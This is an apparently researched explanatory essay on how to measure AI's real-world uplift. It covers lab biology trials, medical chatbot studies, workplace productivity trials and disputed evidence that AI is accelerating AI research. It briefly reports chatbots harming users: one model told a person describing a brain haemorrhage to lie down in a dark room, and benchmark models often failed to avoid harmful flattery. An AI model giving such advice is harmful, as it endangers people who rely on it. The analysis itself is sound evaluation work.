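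Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding people who dropped out gives up some of the protection of random assignment, and because this was one of several comparisons.

The researchers then looked at how far people got by tracking 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps aren't independent evidence, since the same people attempted them and had to finish the early ones to reach the later ones. Using a statistical model that combined the five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, although the researchers chose this analysis after finding that so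 few people had succeeded.

The main criticism is that a trial with only nine successes is too small to provide reassurance about the danger. Hong and colleagues acknowledge its low statistical power, but reply that the combined analysis still suggests an average benefit above 2.6-fold is unlikely. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could do better. The trial also didn't test whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

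People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as another sign that people used AI unskillfully. But people may also ask for more help when they are struggling, which could hide a benefit.

Written tests gave a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

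The lowest plausible benefit in the written study is just above the highest plausible benefit in the laboratory's combined analysis. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because they measure different things and a ratio has less room to grow when the control group does well. For example, when 55.3% succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8, even if everyone with AI succeeds.

The size of the gap still makes sense. A novice can submit a model's written answer without understanding it, but has to do laboratory work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Novices may also be unable to tell when a model's advice is wrong. High scores on written tests are therefore good evidence that a model can supply knowledge, but they can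 greatly overstate how much it helps a novice in the laboratory.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

People can also go wrong when describing symptoms to a chatbot, which takes no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

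Doctors supplied the correct answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, so they could compare people alone, models alone and people with models. Relevant conditions got lost in two places:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

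With every model, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition.

The first loss came partly from users who left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, users began with incomplete information, and in only seven of these did they add to it later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

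The second loss came when users decided which suggestions to believe. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users gave one in their answers, so in at least 31% of cases the user left out a relevant condition that the model had named. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

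People without a chatbot did better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If a third of chatbot users named one, this implies that about 47% of people without a chatbot did. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and about 43% of all those answers were right.

The gap between models alone and people using them may be partly due to scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, they had more chances to be right. Scores for the choice of care don't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56.3% and no group of users exceeded 44.2%. This gap of at least 12 points is much smaller than the gap for conditions, but still substantial.

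Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient in place of a person, it chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' results on each scenario were only weakly related to people's choice of care and unrelated to the conditions people named.

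An evaluator can still have a model play the timber merchant when testing the joinery's agent, since the merchant only has to answer a question about a bill. But a model shouldn't stand in for the bookkeepers in a trial of whether the agent helps them, because their habits and misunderstandings are part of what the trial measures.

The strongest criticism of the study is that it ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether patients would benefit or the gap between model and user would grow. That uncertainty is a good reason to repeat the trial rather than assume the old result still holds. Better questions from the model could recover missing symptoms, and a single clear recommendation might also reduce the second loss.

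Bean and colleagues also used fictional scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, so participants had no real symptoms or fear.

### Comparing AI with doctors

AI can beat doctors in a study without improving care. In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to make a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for general physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was correct 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would also have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests.

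The study is more realistic than an exam in one respect, because the system started with only the patient's first complaint and had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, describes how this worked for the published cases. A language model called the Gatekeeper held the case record and revealed information when the doctor or the AI asked for it. Participants in the Oxford trial lost most of the models' benefit by forgetting symptoms or ignoring good advice, which the Gatekeeper couldn't do.

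The study compares AI alone with doctors alone and has no group of doctors or patients using AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. The missing group matters because an AI system's ability doesn't automatically carry over to the doctors who use it. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

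The doctors were also a weak comparison for the hardest cases. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the doctors were generalists working individually, while such cases usually go to specialists or teams. The system's 47-point lead therefore overstates its advantage over the people who normally handle these cases.

Another criticism is that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for coordinating models, adds little to the best models. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, enough to achieve about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors. Adding MAI-DxO raised the score by about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. It made no significant difference on emergency cases.

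Microsoft's researchers reply, according to Inc. Russia, that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy. A company spokesperson added that coordination helps improve accuracy and cost together, and the saving supports this. The results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, are more favourable. Coordination raised its score on the difficult cases from 72% to nearly 87%, though it again made no difference on emergency cases.

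Newer studies are moving from written cases to real patients. In October 2026, Google and Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, published a study in *The Lancet* that tested an AI system called AMIE in urgent-care visits while doctors watched in real time. Microsoft plans a study with the same hospital in which patients who agree will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This may also be a fairer comparison than one with generalists working alone, because the doctors' decisions will come from ordinary hospital care.

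Such a comparison will show how often the system and the doctors disagree, and perhaps which was right, but not whether doctors make better decisions with the system's advice. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, says of another study that the open question is how to bring such a system into clinical work in a way that improves care. To answer it, a hospital could randomly choose which doctors see the recommendations before deciding, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups.

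## Measuring effects in workplaces and the economy

The impact of AI is the difference its actual use makes to outcomes such as output, quality, pay and jobs, compared with what would have happened without it. A system can be capable of a task, and help the people who do it, without changing what their organisation produces. For example, doctors may make better decisions with an AI system's advice without their hospital treating more patients or keeping them healthier.

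### From ability to outcome

Suppose an accounting practice has ten bookkeepers who work a total of 400 hours a week. In a trial, the vendor's agent saved each user ten hours a week, not counting the time spent checking its work. If all ten bookkeepers saved that much, the practice would save 100 hours a week, or 25%.

Only six of them adopt the agent, which cuts the saving to 60 hours. Two of the six still match every payment by hand, so they save nothing and the total falls to 40. The other four each spend three hours a week checking the agent's entries, which leaves 28 hours, or 7%. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) points out that tests of a model alone miss the time spent checking, because even a correct answer may need a lot of it.

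The 28 hours may still not produce any more finished accounts if a partner who is already fully booked has to sign off every close. Software companies have the same problem, and Kwa (2026) notes that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. At the joinery, a close might take ten days, six of them spent waiting for suppliers' bills. An agent that halves the other four days of work would shorten the close to eight days, and even an instant agent couldn't get it below six.

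Client demand also limits how many books the practice can close. CFO Brew (2025) reports that, in the accounting data Choi and Xie analysed, accountants who used AI handled 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, but the number of different clients did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those using AI may have dealt with the same clients more often, which could mean better service but isn't the same as 55% more business.

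### Randomised access inside firms

A company can choose at random which employees get a new tool first, then use its ordinary records to compare the groups. This has the advantages of random assignment, and because people do their normal jobs, nobody has to invent or submit tasks for the study.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three such trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Microsoft's trial ran from September 2022 to April 2023, and Accenture's from July to December 2023. In the third, an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave its teams access in random order in the autumn of 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) a programmer completed each week, which is a rough measure of work done.

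The table gives the estimated change in pull requests among programmers who used Copilot, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares how output changed for programmers who had taken up Copilot and those who hadn't, regardless of their random assignment.

| Company | Programmers | Using random assignment | Comparing users with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% (13) | +8% (2) |
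| Accenture | 320 | +18% (19) | +53% (9) |
| Unnamed company | 3,054 | +54% (43) | +2% (2) |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | +26% (10) | +6% (2) |

The combined gain of 26% has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Companies with more precise estimates get more weight, and Microsoft gets about 64% of the total. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

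The comparison without random assignment looks far more precise, but it gives a much lower figure at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. Some of the difference may be chance, since even the combined gap of 20 points is only about two standard errors. The two methods also measure the effect on somewhat different people. Still, a small standard error doesn't rule out bias caused by who chose to use the tool.

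The 26% applies to people who used Copilot because their company offered it, and many who were offered it didn't use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised this to 42.5%. At that rate of use, a 27% gain among users averages out to about 12% across everyone with access. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for the whole staff needs the lower figure, though it will rise if more people start using the tool.

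More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%, which is a good sign. But Accenture's programmers compiled their code 92% more often while the share of successful attempts fell by 17%, perhaps because they accepted suggestions and then compiled to test them.

### Comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't

Most firms adopt AI without any random assignment. Researchers then often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where it ended up. Suppose some small firms start using the vendor's agent in January and others don't:

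| | Days to close, year before | Days to close, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Other firms | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Both groups improved, perhaps because banks began to supply cleaner statements. Subtracting the other firms' improvement gives an estimated effect of 3 − 1 = 2 days.

This assumes that the adopters would also have improved by one day without the agent. Earlier records can cast doubt on that. If the adopters had gone from 12 days to 10 in the previous year while the others went from 11 to 10, the adopters were already improving by one more day per year than the others. On that trend, they would have reached 8 days without the agent, so its effect would be only one day. But the trend might have slowed anyway, since the easiest improvements usually come first. A careful report would give both estimates and state the assumption behind each.

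The method can also miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose the other firms improved because their suppliers had begun using AI to send bills sooner. Their one-day improvement is then also a benefit of AI, but the subtraction removes it. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

### Staggered rollouts

When a firm introduces a tool to its staff gradually, researchers can compare workers who have it with those still waiting. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used this design to study 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about a large company's software. The tool, built on an early GPT model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. Most of the rollout happened in late 2020 and early 2021.

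Support workers with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 0.8. But the workers who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it, and support workers generally get faster with experience. Comparing each worker with their own past and adjusting for the month and their time in the job gave an estimated gain of 0.3 chats an hour, or 15%, so more than half of the raw gap had other causes.

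The estimate is reliable only if the timing of access was unrelated to how workers' performance would have changed anyway. Managers chose who got access first, and they might have favoured workers who were about to improve. But their choices were limited because two trainers ran all the training sessions in small groups, and managers split each team across sessions to keep the chats staffed. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 workers received the tool, found effects of similar size.

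As another check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the date each worker got access with the date the worker's team first got it, which is less likely to depend on a manager's opinion of that worker. This gave a gain of 0.55 chats an hour, nearly twice the main estimate. The evidence that the tool helped is strong, but the size of the gain is less certain than one would assume from the 15% figure alone.

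The effect also varied widely around the average. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no increase and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Customers don't have more problems just because support workers are faster. If the number of chats stays the same and workers handle 15% more of them per hour, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. It could use the saved time to cut jobs, shorten waiting times or give workers longer breaks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or on how many people the company wanted to employ, so they couldn't measure the gain's effect on either.

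### Records for a whole labour market

Government records can track pay and jobs across many employers, but they rarely show who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of Danish workers to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupations. The survey, from late 2024, has about 25,000 responses from workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accounting, programming and teaching. The records run to December 2024, when ChatGPT had been out for two years and was still the dominant chatbot.

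Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and gave training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Even where employers did none of these things, about 41% had tried one.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for it with difference-in-differences and found no effect of chatbots on users' earnings or hours. Their confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large time savings.

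Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also showed no change in total hours. Employment of young workers had fallen in several of these occupations, as it had in the United States, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that adopted chatbots. Even the largest decline consistent with the data at those workplaces would explain only about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

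One serious objection, known as the missing intercept, is that chatbots could have held down pay or hiring at every firm, whether or not it used them. In reply, Humlum and Vestergaard show that the eleven occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the economy stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. This makes a large hidden effect unlikely, although people may not know why they didn't get a raise or an interview.

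Another limitation is that pay and hours do not measure output. The researchers had firms' financial records only up to 2022, so they could not test whether adopters produced more. Pay may also respond only weakly to productivity. Slashdot's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which put average time savings at 3%. The 2026 analysis would probably have detected a 3% rise in pay, but it could have missed the effect if only a third of that gain had reached workers.

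Chatbot users did become more likely to move into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that chatbots raised their pay, since people often change occupation for better pay.

The Danish result is strong evidence against large average effects on pay and hours by the end of 2024, but the records end before coding agents spread. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Yotzov and colleagues, which also found widespread AI adoption but little perceived effect on employment or revenue productivity.

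In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), an analysis of 26,104 Europeans who use computers at work, AI users were about 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to report that tasks had disappeared, and 10 points more likely to report new ones. These associations don't establish that AI caused the changes, because people may be more likely to turn to AI in jobs that are already changing.

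### Usage logs and minutes saved

AI companies can observe how people use their products almost as it happens. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated each task's value by comparing it with freelance job postings, and found that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over that period. The rise appeared in almost every kind of work, so a shift towards better-paid fields can't explain all of it. But this method estimates what it would cost to hire someone for a task, not how much the user gained.

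Researchers can also use logs to estimate how much time AI saves. In another study, Anthropic had Claude examine 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The conversations don't include what the user did afterwards, such as checking an answer or throwing it away.

Failures also reduce the saving because someone has to redo the work, as in the GDPval calculation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic halved its productivity estimates in January 2026 after taking failures into account. Among requests sent by customers' software, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of tasks over five hours.

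Success fell much more slowly with task length in ordinary conversations, which Anthropic attributes to users correcting Claude as they go. Users also choose the tasks. People who have learned that a chatbot is bad at reconciling accounts stop asking it to, so its failures at that job stop appearing in the logs. The average saving on logged tasks therefore can't be applied to the rest of a person's work.

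METR (2026) used a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that coding agents made the staff's AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit. One reason, which Epoch AI gives in its own study of coding agents, is that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

If the joinery's agent writes a monthly cash-flow report that would take a bookkeeper eight hours, a log will record nearly eight hours saved. But if the firm never had such a report before, the agent hasn't shortened anyone's working day.

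Real time savings can also leave output unchanged. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. If those other tasks come before a bottleneck, such as the partner's signature, the work waits longer there. Some of the saved time also goes to work that AI creates. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance.

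### Harms, delayed effects and whose outcomes count

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of using it. For example, a system might misclassify a payment, and over time the bookkeeper using it might stop noticing such errors. MIT Sloan reports one warning sign from Choi and Xie's research: accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even on uncertain transactions.

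Accountants find some mistakes only at the end of the year, so a short study can measure the time saved but miss the time spent on corrections. Suppose the adopting firms close in 7 days instead of 10, but later reopen one close in four and spend 4 days correcting it. Their true average is 8 days. If the other firms reopen none, the estimated effect falls from 2 days to 1. A study of month-end closing should therefore continue at least until the firms' accountants have prepared the annual accounts.

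Delayed effects can also be good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages, when the AI tool gave no suggestions, support workers who had used it still did better than they had before using it, apparently because they had learned from it. The tool could also cause problems later, because it was trained on the best workers' chats, and those workers increasingly followed its suggestions instead of writing their own replies. Future versions might then have fewer good new answers to train on.

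Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on whom the researchers measure. Cui and colleagues used the companies' measures of programming output, which don't show whether the programmers worked longer in the evenings. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which people using generative AI took on more tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. An employer who counted only finished tasks might consider that an improvement.

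AI can also add to the workload of people who never use it. About 10% of Danish teachers who had not used chatbots said chatbots had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend involving the people affected when choosing a study's goals, before collecting any data.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) let outside experts propose criteria for how a chatbot should treat people, such as guiding a student's reasoning instead of just giving the answer. Ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The benchmark measures the chatbots' conduct rather than impact as defined here, because another model plays the user in every conversation. Finding out whether students learned more would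 require a study of real students.

Asking more people also doesn't guarantee agreement. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about where encouragement becomes harmful flattery. At the joinery, the owner may care most about a fast close, the bookkeeper about leaving on time, and the timber merchant about prompt payment. If the close gets faster but the merchant has to chase more unpaid bills, a combined score would hide the conflict, so the study should report each outcome separately.

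## A disputed case: how much AI speeds up AI research

The people who build AI agents are some of their heaviest users. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at list prices. If agents speed up AI research, each model could help produce the next one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Evidence from November 2026 on how much AI speeds up AI research looks contradictory. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI reported that its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The writer Ramez Naam then used OpenAI's records to argue that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

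### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

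The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

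METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without the extra help from AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). At the ends of METR's range, the factor would be 1.2 and 2.1.

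"Twice as fast as before" is therefore a different claim from "twice as fast as without AI". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A factor of 1.7 is consistent with that. However, Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the effect compared with no AI could be larger. METR saw a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

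The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size, because METR compared one company with its own past and had no control group. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Ruling out training compute as the cause doesn't rule out their explanation, since companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

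Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, its growth would be 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only about 1.5 times a normal rate of 13 points a year.

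OpenAI's models provide a rough comparison. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's index has therefore risen only 17% faster. But the indexes use different benchmarks, and Epoch AI's period includes the months when progress may have sped up, so this is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

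### What staff reported

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had results from informal staff polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

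In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already given little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's first trial, for example, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The 12-fold figure could be accurate without contradicting METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of a project. The other half is spent waiting for experiments to finish and takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

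A more exact poll question would help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if every technical employee could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee answering a quick poll has probably not made this comparison.

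### Independence and redaction

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything non-public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material was missing and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know that METR had further reasons for its conclusions, but they can't judge them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible. McCandlish's argument is a reason not to publish the full report, but a much weaker reason not to show it in confidence to a second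 group of reviewers, who could say whether they reached the same estimate.

METR is also not fully independent of AI companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR needs their cooperation for future studies, which could make it reluctant to criticise them.

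It isn't obvious which result would have pleased Anthropic, though. Rapid progress worries people who care about safety, but it may attract investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the team wasn't looking for a particular answer.

OpenAI has published more detail about its agents' work, but OpenAI itself did the measuring.

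### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its researchers gave to agents in the course of their jobs. Between March and October 2026, estimated success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

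| Kind of task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

OpenAI described its method for calculating these rates in September and, according to Naam, updated it for the November report. In the September version, an AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped the sessions by the estimated time a person would have needed. The rates don't come from a fixed test, and nobody timed people on the same tasks.

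OpenAI also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If the classifier can judge only 70 of 100 sessions and counts 32 of those as successes, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Human help also makes the figures harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. It also announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that description and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone.

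### Naam's argument

Naam begins with METR's 80% time horizon. Forecasters estimate it for models METR hasn't tested by using the rule of thumb that it doubles with each five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam compares these estimates with horizons calculated from the companies' own records, which come to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies about nine hours and six hours. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, and concludes that the charts are misleading about present ability and future growth. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to question forecasts of very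 rapid progress.

The rule of thumb can't explain the whole gap. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October. Four hours is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes.

But concluding from this comparison that benchmarks exaggerate agents' ability requires three doubtful assumptions: that both figures measure the same ability, that they count success in the same way, and that they come from comparable tasks that nobody selected for the agents.

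### Whether the two horizons are comparable

The two measures may be based on people who work at different speeds. Naam concedes that the people METR times may be up to ten times slower than experts in the work. If they are ten times slower and OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

Witkin also quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones: METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of scarce resources, and rarely penalize a single mistake. An agent could therefore do worse on real research than on METR's tasks even if both took people equally long. Here Naam's comparison shows a real weakness in the agents, not just a difference in timing.

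Success is also harder to define for real work. METR's old suite used automatic scoring, but in METR's study with project maintainers, human grading cut one model's horizon to about a sixth. A similar difference could explain much of Naam's gap. However, TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If OpenAI's classifier misses some of these mistakes, the company's success rates are too high and the true gap is even larger.

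Selection mainly affects the trend. OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes can also hide improvement. Suppose that in June researchers give agents 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents succeed on 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 50%. By October the agents have improved to 80% and 30%, but researchers now delegate 40 routine tasks and 60 hard ones, so the overall rate is still 50%.

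OpenAI's September report contains evidence of selection in both directions. Researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hide improvement. They were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. The table below applies METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates, using three hours and six hours as the typical lengths in the two groups of tasks:

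| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

In the same records, the horizon grows rapidly at 50% success and very little at 80%. For comparison, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown by a factor of 3.8 over the seven months. The 80% figures are sensitive to small errors because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes instead of 17. Naam had monthly rates for several task lengths, which may make his estimate more reliable, but errors in the estimated lengths would still distort it. If some tasks labelled as 15 minutes take hours, agents will fail more of the apparently short tasks, and the 80% horizon will look too short.

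Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a researcher can delegate nine hours of work and expect a correct result 80% of the time. The evidence is weaker that agents are improving much more slowly than METR's trend indicates, because it depends on the success level and on what researchers chose to delegate.

Neither point contradicts METR's estimate for Anthropic, because METR learned at the company that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and agents that often fail can still save time. Suppose a researcher gives ten three-hour tasks to an agent that succeeds on 46% of them, and spends half an hour per task instructing it and checking the result. That takes five hours, and redoing the failures takes about 16, so the total is about 21 hours instead of 30, or 1.4 times as fast.

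### The reliance on easily checked tasks

Critics' stronger objection to the acceleration estimate is that Anthropic's index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, which are also the easiest tasks to train models on. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the real improvement. Newsroom America notes that other work, such as choosing a research direction, is much harder to train for because success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm.

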